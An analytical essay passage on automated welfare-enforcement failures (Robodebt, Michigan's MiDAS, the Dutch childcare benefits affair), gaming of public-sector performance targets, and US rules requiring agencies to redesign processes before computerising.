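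Priergaard is right about the savings demand. The Commission's budget proposals would require officials to state whether a measure needs a change in the law, disclose the legal advice and document the assumptions behind the projected savings. An honest official could do all three and still have to find the money by chasing claimants. Priergaard is a little unfair about the division between departments, because the Commission did ask for an immediate and full review of how the welfare portfolio is organised. But a review may change nothing, and the government accepted this one only in principle. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) still listed it as ongoing 16 months after the Commission reported.

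That update marked 28 of the 56 recommendations as implemented, and work has continued since then. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* stated that the government had carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies answer the Ombudsman. It added that these changes should be enough to prevent the same type of corrupt conduct, which is a narrower assurance than saying they would prevent another Robodebt.

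The largest gap concerns automation itself. The Commission asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review and public access to the rules, and to consider setting up a body to audit the systems. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the independent MP Kate Chaney told Parliament in September 2026 that the government had done neither, and introduced a bill to do both. Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for the Attorney-General replied that consultations were continuing. It adds that at least 23 federal agencies automate decisions and only four disclose it on their websites.

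Meanwhile, the government has kept automating. For most of a year, an automated tool decided support packages for older people at home, and assessors could not override results they thought were wrong. After complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, the government agreed to allow changes, but only to results that are "clearly incorrect". *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the government would resume some of its most severe automated welfare penalties, which it had begun suspending more than two years earlier because of faulty software and failures to follow social security policy. Employment officials promised software changes and better training, while welfare advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

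Robodebt therefore gives the catalyst view only weak support. It led to a public inquiry and real changes to the way lawyers and budget officials work. But those changes followed a court case and a change of government, and they did not alter the rule that made enforcement attractive.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The incentive at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was more direct. The penalty for fraud under state law was up to four times the amount wrongly received, on top of repayment and interest. An honest $1,000 mistake brought in $1,000, but if the agency called it fraud, the claimant could owe $5,000 before interest. The penalties went into a fund that the state could use to run the agency. The fund grew from about $3 million in 2011 to more than $150 million by late 2016.

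In October 2013 the agency replaced an old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, and cut about a third of its staff. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. When they differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped using. One question asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. If no answer came within ten days, MiDAS could find the person guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case. Lawyers for claimants also alleged that the system spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly over the weeks of the quarter, which is Robodebt's error on a smaller scale.

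The automation removed an official's judgement about intent. An overpayment can be calculated, but fraud requires intent to deceive, and a missed deadline is very weak evidence of that.

When the agency later reviewed its findings, it reversed about 93% of a first batch of 22,427 automated cases, the figure most accounts quote. The full review found that 85% of the 40,195 cases MiDAS had decided alone between October 2013 and August 2015 were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 cases in which an official had taken some part. Together that makes roughly 44,000 false findings of fraud.

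People working for the same agency, under the same penalties, wrongly accused claimants in 44% of the cases they were involved in. That figure should have been low if only the software had been faulty. Full automation seems to have made a bad practice about twice as inaccurate. The comparison is rough, because MiDAS had already flagged many of the cases that officials saw, and the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

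Many claimants did not learn that the state had accused them of fraud until it seized a tax refund or part of their wages. Legal-aid lawyers noticed the pattern, and in April 2015 a group of claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court. That summer, nearly two years after MiDAS began, the agency stopped making fraud findings by software alone. By August 2017 it had refunded about $21 million. In a separate case, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages under the state constitution, and that October the state agreed to pay $20 million to claimants, some of whom had waited nine years.

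Michigan has since weakened, but not removed, its incentive to classify overpayments as fraud rather than error. A law passed at the end of 2017 reduced the penalty for a first offence to the amount wrongly received, and for later offences to one and a half times that amount. A claimant found to have committed fraud for the first time now owes twice the amount wrongly received, down from five times.

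This gives the catalyst view some support. MiDAS left a record of every finding, so the agency could recheck more than 62,000 cases and publish an error rate, which would have been far harder with paper files and scattered decisions. But the records had existed since 2013, and the agency examined them only after lawyers, a congressman, reporters and the state's auditors made it do so. The state's use of AI in food assistance in 2026 has again raised the question of who examines a system's decisions, and why.

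### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance, based on an estimate, and settles the correct amount later. In 2013 journalists revealed that a gang had collected Dutch benefits in the names of Bulgarians who barely lived in the Netherlands. Politicians demanded action, and the cabinet gave the authority extra money to fight fraud on condition that the work earned back its cost. A team funded this way has to find enough fraud each year to cover its costs, even if less fraud than that exists.

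From 2013 the authority used a program that learned from past cases and scored applications by their risk of being wrong. One of the indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, but they saw the scores without the reasons for them. Nobody had to state why they suspected a family any more, and officials could not easily dismiss a suspicion without knowing the reason for it.

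Most of the damage came at the next stage, from decisions made by people. The authority read the law to mean that parents who could not account for their whole contribution had no right to any of the allowance. Suppose a family's childcare costs €10,000 a year, the state pays 90% and the parents can prove only €9,800 of the spending. Under a proportionate correction, they would repay €180. The authority would have demanded all €9,000, fifty times as much. It also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they used a childcare agency that its fraud team suspected.

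Nobody can give an error rate comparable to Michigan's, because the authority kept no clean list of fraud findings to recheck. About 70,000 parents applied for redress, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Some of these families came to the authority's attention through tips or their childcare agency rather than the risk score, so the affair is weaker evidence about software than people often assume.

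Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, began to challenge the decisions in 2014. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of about 230 families in 2017. That year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the authority, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors did not act on her advice. Two members of parliament and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL News forced the matter into the open in 2018 and 2019. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

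The government promised at least €30,000 to every wronged parent. It intended the flat sum to speed up payment, but officials still had to decide who qualified, and many parents then waited years for a decision on their further losses. The cabinet had set aside about €500 million in early 2020, and the cost has since risen to several billion. Parliament also allowed proportionate recovery and added a hardship clause, and the authority stopped using the risk model. These changes address the rule and the software, but they do not by themselves settle how future fraud teams should justify their budgets.

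### Would a lawful or well-tested system have been enough?

All three agencies had a financial reason to accuse people and accused far too many. This doesn't show that the incentive caused the harm, or that only changing the incentive would have prevented it. Lawful design and competent testing are easier to achieve than budget reform, so if either would have been enough, the strict reform-first view is too demanding.

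The anti-corruption commission thinks that if the department had sought competent independent legal advice before submitting the Robodebt proposal, the government would very likely have approved the scheme only after changing the law, "if at all". On this view, a lawyer whom the department's managers could not avoid or mislead would have been enough to stop the scheme, without any reform of the budget.

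But a government can change the law. In 2016, Australia's Parliament removed the six-year limit on recovering welfare debts, with the opposition's support. If it had also authorised averaging, the student in the example would have faced the same invented debt of 5,525, and her lawyers would have had no case. The Dutch affair shows that this worry is realistic, because the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing recoveries until October 2019, and families who challenged them there lost for years.

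The incentive also affected whether anyone followed the legal advice. Information Age reports that Withnell knew excluding automatic averaging would make the scheme "physically and economically untenable". A lawful version would have needed an official to investigate each case, and it could never have produced the promised savings. The people who had to choose between the law and the savings were also responsible for delivering the savings. Under these conditions, a legal check works only if someone outside the department controls it.

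Both systems would have been easy to test. With an error rate of 85%, a random sample of 20 automated fraud findings in Michigan would have contained about 17 false ones. In Australia, an official could have checked a few hundred debts calculated from averaged income against payslips. The Australian department ran a pilot in 2015, but the Ombudsman found in 2017 that it had never modelled how much it might over-recover. Like the hypothetical debt agency, the department had little to gain from checking.

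Getting an agency to act on evidence of a fault is harder than finding the evidence. By early 2017 Australian officials had received thousands of complaints about Robodebt, and five tribunal rulings soon followed. This was better evidence than most tests provide, but officials changed the letters, improved the website, renamed the programme and kept averaging incomes. HMRC also had poor metrics, yet it restored a payroll check within weeks of seeing trouble. One difference is that HMRC could correct its procedure and keep much of its expected savings, whereas Robodebt had almost no expected savings without averaging. Testing is probably enough only when an agency can fix the fault without losing most of the savings.

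Evidence from Australia also counts against blaming the incentive alone. The delivery department had faced demands for savings for decades, and throughout that time it had matched data with officials checking the results. The pressure stayed much the same, but the harm grew enormously once officials no longer did those checks. In 2019 the government announced that it would take income data directly from employers' payroll reports, which would make averaging over the year unnecessary. It expected to save A$2.1 billion over five years, more than it had first expected from Robodebt. Those savings were only a forecast, and the pandemic delayed the start. Still, a government under the same pressure chose a design without Robodebt's central fault, so the pressure did not make averaging inevitable. Priergaard also accepts, according to ANU's summary of the research, that institutions did not make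 Robodebt inevitable.

On balance, an independent legal check would probably have prevented Robodebt, and a small test whose results could halt the launch would have prevented most of MiDAS's false findings. Neither measure would have saved many of the Dutch families, because the courts upheld the rule that ruined them and officials applied it as intended. Before launch, each country lacked someone with the authority to stop the programme and no need for its revenue. Defenders of the strict view may call appointing such a person a change of incentives. If so, it is a much smaller change than rewriting a national budget process, and a government could make it before a launch.

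### What three failures cannot show

These cases are famous because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often automation fails when an agency is under pressure to save money. Three disasters among six such programmes would be a strong reason to stop, while three among 600 would suggest that most agencies avoid them. Nobody has counted the programmes. Successful ones do not lead to royal commissions, and some harmful ones may have escaped notice because their victims paid or never found a lawyer.

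All three failures happened under bad incentives, but this is weak evidence that the incentives caused them, because almost every public body is under pressure to save money. Suppose that 90% of automated programmes run under such pressure and that it has no effect on whether they fail. There would still be a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) that three failures picked at random had all been under it. The evidence would be stronger if savings targets were rarer among programmes that went well.

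The details of these cases are more informative than their number because they link money to particular choices. Withnell knew that a lawful scheme would not pay, calling a mistake fraud brought a fivefold return, and Dutch fraud work had to recover its cost. These details establish that incentives can cause this kind of damage and show how, but they don't show how much the damage falls when the incentive changes.

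## Can public-sector metrics be fixed at all?

Supporters of the reform-first view assume that a public body can fix its incentives if it tries. Governments have tried for decades, usually without automation in mind, and researchers have studied some of these attempts closely. The richest evidence comes from the English health service, which imposed severe consequences for missing waiting-time targets after 2000, while the rest of the United Kingdom did not.

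### How English hospitals met their targets

The Department of Health began rating English hospitals in 2001, after 40 years of long waits in the National Health Service (NHS), and added ambulance services in 2002. Each organisation received up to three stars a year based on about 50 targets, with most of the weight on a few of them. The department published the ratings, and managers with poor ones risked losing their jobs.

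The reported figures improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of emergency patients spent more than four hours in the department, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. Since 1996, ambulance services had had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. Once the target counted towards the star ratings, even the worst service got close to 70%.

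*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined how much of this improvement was real, using evidence from inspectors, auditors and doctors, and found a good deal of gaming. A third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times, and some records showed a spike of arrivals at eight minutes. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside the door until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others cancelled operations and brought in extra staff for the measurement period. Nine hospital trusts had improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In the worst case, at least 25 people lost their sight after an eye clinic met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target.

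Patients also remembered their visits differently from the official record. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had left within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they had.

Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew whether the targets had worked, because the hospitals supplied much of the data themselves and no one audited it systematically. They suspected that ministers were in no hurry to fill this "audit hole". The inquiries they catalogued found that between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target, depending on the inquiry, but these figures don't show whether patients were better or worse off overall.

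### The comparison with Scotland

To judge the effect of targets, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without them. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compares England with Scotland. The two countries shared a health policy until 1999. Afterwards Scotland kept a limit on waits, at first 12 months compared with England's 18, but enforced it weakly and didn't publish hospitals' results or punish their managers. The paper takes patients who joined the lists for non-emergency treatment between 1997 and 2004, leaves out the year of transition, and subtracts the change in Scottish waits from the change in English ones.

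By this measure, the English regime cut the average wait by 13 days. It cut the 90th-percentile wait, which only one patient in ten exceeds, by 55 days. Relative to Scotland, English hospitals also admitted 11% more non-emergency patients, and deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points. There was no sign that English hospitals neglected emergencies or sent people home sooner.

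More than half of the 55-day difference came from waits getting longer in Scotland. The published coefficients imply that the 90th percentile wait fell by about 21 days in England and rose by about 34 in Scotland. The 55-day estimate is therefore right only if English waits would otherwise have lengthened as Scottish ones did. That is plausible, since waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed a similar path to Scotland's, but English patients would have noticed an improvement smaller than 55 days. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, found that the size of the difference depended on whether it used published or unpublished data, although long waits in England fell relative to Scotland either way.

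Propper and colleagues looked for gaming too. For each English hospital, they calculated the share of waiting patients who would breach the target unless treated by the end of the quarter. When that share rose by one percentage point, the hospital admitted just under 1% more patients. But it also suspended about 2% more, which stopped their waiting-time clocks, and removed nearly 3% more from the list altogether. Propper and colleagues think this was probably harmless, because death rates didn't rise. They concede that these rates cover only people who received treatment. The rates therefore exclude anyone a hospital wrongly removed from the list, just as a count of successful appeals excludes families who give up on a benefit.

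### Four hours in the emergency department

The four-hour emergency target attracted the most criticism, and two studies of it seem at first to disagree. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, examined all 155 hospital trusts in England between 2003 and 2006. They found that waits fell dramatically, with no evidence of any of the side effects critics had predicted.

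Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, did find side effects, along with a large benefit. They used records of individual visits from 2011 to 2013. A graph of how long patients stayed has an enormous spike just before four hours. They used the visits well away from the spike to estimate the smooth curve they would have seen without the target, then used that curve to calculate how many patients staff had hurried because of the target. They then compared treatment and survival, assuming that staff didn't systematically choose which patients to hurry. The patients' ages and use of ambulances supported this assumption, though there was a slight imbalance between men and women.

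The target shortened affected patients' visits by 19 minutes, a figure that Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) revised to 21 in the published version. It also raised their chance of admission to a ward by 4.6 percentage points, or about 12%. These extra patients received hardly any extra treatment, so many of the admissions seem to have been made just to meet the target. The extra admissions raised costs by about 5%. Even so, deaths among affected patients within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. After a year, the reduction was about 3%. Deaths fell most for the diagnoses where the target saved the most time, but fell no further where it caused the most admissions. This suggests that faster care, rather than the extra admissions, saved lives.

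These findings are compatible, mainly because the researchers measured different things. Bevan and Hood collected instances of gaming, while Propper and colleagues estimated an average over a whole country. Twenty-five people going blind is a disaster, but it would not show up in national death rates. The spike at four hours is ambiguous. Bevan and Hood list it as a sign of gaming, while Gruber and colleagues use it to estimate the benefit they report. Both can be right if staff treated some of those patients sooner and merely stopped the clock for others.

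Kelman and Friedman's result is harder to reconcile with the placeholder admissions, but they studied an earlier period. By 2011, a hospital that missed the overall target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, roughly twice what it earned from an average patient. A distortion confined to patients near the four-hour mark might also not show up in a hospital's overall figures.

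Christian Schuster, a professor of public management, is more pessimistic. In *Performance, not theatre*, he uses the ambulance services to argue that a target can improve the numbers without producing more value for the public. The gaming he describes is real, but he is more certain than the evidence justifies, because it doesn't show how many ambulances actually arrived sooner.

The emergency target probably worked as well as it did because waiting itself is bad for very sick people. A hospital that shortened the wait did some good even if its managers cared only about their star ratings. But a welfare office can raise its count of fraud findings by accusing innocent people, which benefits nobody except the office, so that kind of metric needs much more repair than a waiting time does.

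### Targets that nobody could meet

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans, set a goal in 2011 of seeing patients within 14 days. Results counted in managers' performance reviews, and so towards their bonuses. In 2014 a retired doctor from its Phoenix hospital revealed that staff there kept unofficial waiting lists, and the secretary for veterans affairs later resigned. The department's inspector general checked 226 veterans who, according to official data, had waited an average of 24 days for a first primary-care appointment, and found that they had actually waited an average of 115 days. Another 1,700 veterans were waiting but were not on the official list. In a national audit, 13% of the schedulers interviewed said they had been told to enter a different date from the one the veteran had asked for.

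The department should have known about the schedulers' tricks, because a senior official had circulated a memo describing them in 2010, four years before the scandal. The national audit concluded that hospitals could not have met the 14-day goal with the staff they had, given how quickly demand was growing. The department dropped the goal, and Congress paid for more doctors and for private treatment. But in 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the new measure still left out the time that new patients spent waiting for a scheduler to contact them, because it started from the date that the patient preferred.

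Honest reporting doesn't solve the problem of an impossible target either. The Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024) found that the English NHS was missing nine of eleven national waiting-time targets, and called for a limited number of targets based on how much care the NHS could provide. Hospitals had last met the emergency target in 2015, according to National Health Executive's *New research lays waiting time target failures bare*. That target, which seems to have saved lives, was still in force years after hospitals had stopped meeting it.

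### Measuring the wrong thing accurately

American job-training programmes show how hard it is to repair a metric when the goal is difficult to observe. Under a 1982 law, more than 620 local centres trained poor and unemployed people, and the federal Department of Labor gave modest budget increases to the centres that performed best. The programmes aimed to raise people's earnings over their working lives, but the department used much more convenient measures, including the share of trainees who had a job on the day they left.

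Suppose one centre takes 100 people, of whom 80 would have found work anyway, and 82 get jobs. Another takes 100 people, of whom 30 would have found work anyway, and 50 get jobs. The first centre has the higher employment rate, but it helped two people while the second helped 20. The department adjusted its standards for the local economy and the kind of people each centre served, which reduced the mismatch between employment rates and actual help but could not eliminate it.

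Centres also learned to improve their scores. Some officially enrolled people only after they had found a job. Others kept unsuccessful trainees enrolled in "job clubs" that did not help them, then released them when it would hurt the figures least. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) describes a loop in which the department set a measure, local managers found ways around it, and the department eventually noticed and revised the rules, which gave managers new ways around them. The department had to learn by trial and error because the managers understood the measures better than the people who wrote them.

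Better rules still didn't produce a good proxy. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) compared the short-term measures with the programme's long-term effect on trainees and found them weakly and sometimes perversely related. Measuring wages and employment at a later date didn't help. Finding the true effect took a randomised experiment in which some applicants got training and others had to wait 18 months. The experiment covered 16 centres, lasted seven years and by one estimate cost more than $21 million, so no department could use this method to judge managers every year.

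Critics exaggerated how much the centres chose applicants who would succeed anyway. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems*, accept that this happened, but attribute most of the difference in who took part to people's own choices and to whether they had heard of the programme.

This is fairly encouraging for welfare automation, because it is easier to establish whether an agency paid someone correctly than whether a course changed a trainee's life. A careful reviewer with access to payslips can usually check a payment within weeks. The measurement problem in a fraud programme is often one of cost and willingness, which governments can fix more easily than they can observe a trainee's future earnings.

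### Does managing by numbers work on average?

Evidence from Nigeria casts doubt on trying to repair incentives by adding more of them. In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (2018), Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger studied about 4,700 public projects, such as wells and clinics, run by 63 civil service organisations. They combined independent assessments of how much of each project had been completed with a survey of how the organisations managed their staff. Completion rates were 18% higher where officials had one standard deviation more autonomy (a fairly typical difference between organisations), and 14% lower where managers relied more on incentives and monitoring by the same margin.

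Rasul and Rogger did not assign management styles at random, so some managers may have watched their staff closely because projects were already failing. Their explanation, which resembles the multitask model, is that Nigerian officials did many jobs at once and the rewards covered those jobs badly. Monitoring can still be useful, since only an outside check on the projects showed which organisations had finished them.

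Ed Gerrish's *The Impact of Performance Management on Performance in Public Organizations* (2016) pools 2,188 estimates from 49 studies. On average, performance management improved results slightly. The effect was two to three times larger where managers followed the practices that specialists recommend. The average combines successes and disasters across schools, police forces and job centres, so it does not predict how any one agency will fare. But it is evidence against the belief that every public metric does more harm than good. Following the recommended practices also seems to matter more than the decision to measure.

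### What repair means in practice

The English, New Zealand and American cases all suggest that independent measurement is the most valuable fix, because in each case people produced the numbers used to judge them. Bevan and Hood wanted a separate office for performance data, as well as unannounced inspections. They note that drivers may know where a speed camera is without knowing whether it is switched on.

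Random checks can be cheap because a small audit will catch systematic cheating, though it will miss most occasional lapses. Suppose a hospital has falsified 100 records and an auditor examines a random 5% of all its records. The chance that the auditor misses every false one is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the hospital has falsified only ten, the chance rises to about 60%. The auditor also needs a second source to compare with the record, such as the patient's own account. No audit of records would have caught the placeholder admissions, because the hospitals recorded them truthfully.

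Another repair is to pair a measure with a second one that would reveal cheating on the first. A target for new eye patients is safer when the body also counts overdue follow-ups, and a savings figure is safer when it also counts people wrongly cut off. The number of measures matters much less, because more indicators of speed won't reveal a harm that nobody measures. The star ratings used about 50 measures and still bore no relation to how well hospitals treated adults in critical care.

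Reformers disagree most about punishment. Schuster recommends that governments use performance data for learning rather than for reward and punishment, and the Health Foundation's *On targets* similarly advised English policymakers to rely less on penalties and more on support. This advice is sensible for measures that are easy to fake. But the English ambulance target achieved little in its early years, when missing it had no serious consequences, and response times improved only after it counted towards star ratings. Scotland's gentler approach to waiting lists also did worse than England's harsh one. Strong consequences seem to produce both real effort and false reporting, so it makes sense to attach them only to independently verified numbers.

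Digital records should make all this easier. As Schuster points out, analysts can now compare how quickly local offices process unemployment claims and how many appeals and complaints each one generates, while allowing for differences in caseload. An agency could make these comparisons before automating any decision. The catalyst view is right that computing can help repair a metric, but here it is used to measure the work of officials, who still make the decisions.

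### How long a repair lasts

The best evidence on timing comes from New Zealand. In 2009 its government told hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within six hours. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) followed four hospitals from 2007 to 2012. Among visits recorded as lasting between 360 and 369 minutes, about a tenth should end on exactly 360, the last minute that met the target. At one hospital the share reached 24% in 2011. Hospitals also moved patients into short-stay units next door, where their time no longer counted toward the six hours.

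Gaming grew between 2009 and 2012, after the hospitals had made most of their real improvements. Tenbensel and colleagues attribute the highest levels of gaming more to senior managers' strategies than to ward staff. Nobody independently checked the recorded times. The hospitals also faced less pressure than those in England, with no system of fines, so the absence of the harshest penalties was not enough to prevent gaming.

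A target that changes regularly may stay useful longer than a fixed one. Propper and colleagues found that English patients' waits for non-emergency treatment did not cluster just below the limit, probably because the limit fell every year. A hospital that left patients waiting just within one year's limit would have been in trouble the next year. The NHS later settled on a fixed limit of 18 weeks. Researchers who examined that limit warned, according to Medical Xpress (2023), that hospitals may choose patients by the target instead of by clinical need, since they gain nothing by treating someone who has just joined the list or has already passed the limit. However, tightening a target gives managers a reason to do less than they could if they expect this year's success to become next year's minimum.

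In both New Zealand and the American veterans' hospitals, plain evidence of widespread gaming appeared about three years after a new target. Two cases can't establish a general rule, and Gerrish found little sign that the effects of performance management grow or fade with time. Still, an agency that repairs a metric before automating should expect to recheck it within two or three years, and sooner if it has no independent check. Software may shorten that period, because a supplier that finds a profitable loophole can exploit it in every case the same day.

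### How much repair is enough?

Bevan and Hood admit that none of their proposals would remove gaming completely, and nothing in the American or New Zealand evidence suggests that anyone has done better. If a metric counts as fixed only when it no longer distorts anything, no public body can meet the strict reform-first condition, which then amounts to a permanent ban on automation. A similar rule for hospital targets would have blocked an English emergency-care target that, by Gruber and colleagues' estimate, saved lives even though hospitals gamed it.

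Defenders of the strict view can reasonably reply that a metric good enough to guide doctors may be too poor to hand to software. Doctors working against the clock could meet the target in a fairly harmless way, such as admitting a patient for a few hours, and professional conscience discouraged them from sending a very sick person home. A program given the same target would not favor the safer option unless someone designed it to. An agency should therefore repair a metric further before automating than it would for its own staff.

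But this is an argument for a higher standard, and a standard has to be achievable. It might require an outside body to check a random sample of decisions and publish the number of wrongful denials alongside the savings. Robodebt and MiDAS would have failed that test, but a careful agency could pass it. Once defenders of the strict view accept such a standard, they are arguing about how much repair is enough. The answer will be different for a late hospital appointment, which an agency can put right in a week, and a false accusation of fraud that causes someone to lose their home.

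## Have governments reformed first, or has computing reformed them?

Such a standard protects people only if agencies meet it before they buy the software. The United States has required federal agencies to reform before they computerize since 1996, and auditors have checked several times whether they do. The hope that computers would reform government by themselves is older, and American researchers have been testing it since the 1960s.

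### A duty to redesign first

In August 1996, the Clinger-Cohen Act ended a system in which one central agency had controlled the government's computer purchases since 1965. By the 1990s, buying took so long that agencies were installing obsolete equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Information Technology Management*. The act let each agency do its own buying but required each large one to appoint a chief information officer.

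The act also created a duty to reform before automating, which is still in the U.S. Code under the title *Public Buildings, Property, and Works*. Each agency head must analyse the agency's missions and then revise its processes "as appropriate before making significant investments in information technology". The words "as appropriate" give the agency discretion to decide that nothing needs revising.

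A process here means the steps by which an agency does its work. Other clauses require agencies to measure how well technology supports their programmes, and to compare their processes with similar ones elsewhere on cost, speed, productivity and quality. An agency could count wrongful denials under "quality", but the section does not require it to examine its budget rules or targets. Michigan's unemployment agency was not subject to the act, but a federal agency in its position could probably have complied by simplifying its paperwork, without having to ask why a finding of fraud brought in five times as much as a finding of error.

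One part of the act did experiment with financial incentives, through a pilot scheme that let agencies pay contractors out of the savings that the contractors' systems produced. Agencies hardly used it, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some observers blamed the difficulty of measuring earlier costs, a poor choice of projects and agencies' lack of incentive to take part. If the scheme had caught on, it would have given contractors a new reason to cut spending without fixing the incentives that agencies already had. In a non-binding provision of the act, Congress also said that agencies should cut costs by 5% a year for five years.

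### Raines' Rules

Agencies had weak controls over technology projects when the act took effect. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined five agencies around that time for *Information Technology Investment* (1996). Only the Coast Guard had defined what cost, risk and return it would accept from a project. Four of the five did not systematically check whether finished projects had produced the promised results.

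Congress left enforcement to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget. Government Executive's *Raines' Rules* (1996) reproduced the three questions OMB asked first of any agency planning a large purchase: whether government needed to do the work at all, whether another agency could do it better, and, if not, whether the agency had redesigned the work so that it could spend less and use the technology well.

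In October 1996 OMB's director, Franklin Raines, issued a longer test of eight criteria, which became known as Raines' Rules. *Funding Information Systems Investments* (Raines, 1996) required a major system to serve a core function of government that nobody else could perform efficiently, and to support work processes "that have been simplified or otherwise redesigned". The other five criteria concerned the project itself. Its expected return had to be at least as good as that from other uses of the money, and the new system had to fit the agency's other systems. The agency had to test the system before full use, build it in short stages and tie the contractor's payments to results.

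OMB would normally recommend funding only for projects that met these criteria, so agencies had a financial reason to redesign their work. An agency with a project already under way could ask for money for the redesign. The 28 largest agencies had 18 days to list their major projects and assess each one against the criteria.

The rules had two weaknesses. First, agencies assessed their own projects, and OMB had told GAO only a month earlier that it would rather judge results than inspect each agency's processes. Second, the rules counted lower costs as a return, along with better service and more satisfied customers, so Robodebt's forecast savings would have looked like an excellent return unless someone had marked them down for risk.

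### What the agencies did

Four years later, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee asked 24 large agencies how they were carrying out the act. Twenty-one said they were improving or redesigning their work, according to the committee's October 2000 review, *Strong Executive Leadership*. But fewer than half required redesign before a significant investment, and few said specifically that redesign had come before the funding. In examples from the Departments of Justice and Labor and two other agencies, the work seemed to have changed because of the new technology. Other agencies described automation without mentioning redesign.

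Several agencies cited their compliance with Raines' Rules as proof that they had redesigned their work. The committee found this weak, because an agency could comply just by saying whether redesign had begun. Four years earlier, Raines had set a stricter condition for funding, which referred to processes that agencies had already redesigned.

Some agencies had reasonable excuses. They had spent much of the period preparing their software for the year 2000, and ten of the 24 had already had three or four chief information officers. OMB withdrew Raines's memo that December but moved its content into a standing circular (Federal Register, 2000), so the rules stayed in effect.

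Compliance looked much the same in GAO's *Information Technology Management* (2004), which covered 26 agencies and military services. Eleven fully required new systems to support redesigned work and to use off-the-shelf software as far as possible. Seven met this standard in part and eight did not, though at least one agency fell short only on the software requirement. By contrast, 25 of the 26 required a business case showing that a project's benefits justified its cost. Agencies may have adopted that rule more readily because a business case helps them get money, while a redesign delays the purchase.

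GAO also looked only at written policies, not at whether agencies followed them on individual projects. The Department of Agriculture, which runs American food assistance, had told the Senate that redesign was central to how it applied the act, and that its chief information officer reviewed the work before any major system was designed. About three years later, GAO found that the department had no such requirement. The Department of Veterans Affairs did have a requirement to revise processes, but ten years later nobody had revised a 14-day goal that its staff could not meet, and they were keeping unofficial waiting lists because of it.

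In 2018 GAO listed the duty as one of 35 for chief information officers. GAO had found in 2004 that these officials typically stayed about two years, though they thought they needed three to five years to be effective. The typical stay was about the same in 2011. An official who expects to leave in two years has little to gain from a redesign that delays this year's project and benefits a successor.

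### A stricter rule at the Pentagon

Congress wrote a stricter version of the rule for the Department of Defense. A business system there may not enter development until an official has determined that the department has redesigned the work the system supports. The department can withhold money from a system that does not comply.

Even so, GAO's *DOD Business Systems Modernization* (2013) reported that the department had not completed redesign statements for all its investments. Ten years later, GAO's *Financial Management* (2023) reported that the department's guidance still only partly explained what a project had to show and how the approving official should check it. GAO warned that approval could become a "check the box" exercise. A defence official replied that demanding specific documents would be inefficient.

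The department's compliance data were also unreliable. The records listed 71 systems as not subject to a separate auditing rule, but another database showed that at least 58 of them were relevant to the audit. The people who wanted approval supplied the evidence for it, just as English hospitals had supplied the waiting times that ministers used to judge them. Because "redesigned" had become a metric, they were tempted to report it generously.

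GAO did not compare projects that had followed the rule with projects that had not, so its audits can't show whether redesigning work before automating it made systems better or worse. But a written rule was clearly not enough to ensure good systems. Four of the 11 bodies that fully met the standard in 2004 were the Defense Department and its three military services, and GAO has listed the department's business systems as high-risk since 1995.

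Defenders of the strict reform-first view can rightly say that the United States never tried their rule, since the act left incentives alone and let agencies judge themselves. But their rule would be harder to enforce than the act. An auditor can watch a clerk work and see whether a process has changed. Incentives are less visible, and many, such as budgets and legal penalties, are outside the agency's control. If federal agencies couldn't reliably show that they had simplified their procedures, they would struggle to show that they had fixed their incentives.

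Federal agencies have been slow to modernise. In 2019 GAO named the ten old systems most in need of replacement or repair, and by February 2025 agencies had finished three, according to GAO (2025). Nothing suggests that the duty to redesign caused the delay, so the slow pace is not evidence that agencies are redesigning carefully.

### Four claims about computing and reform

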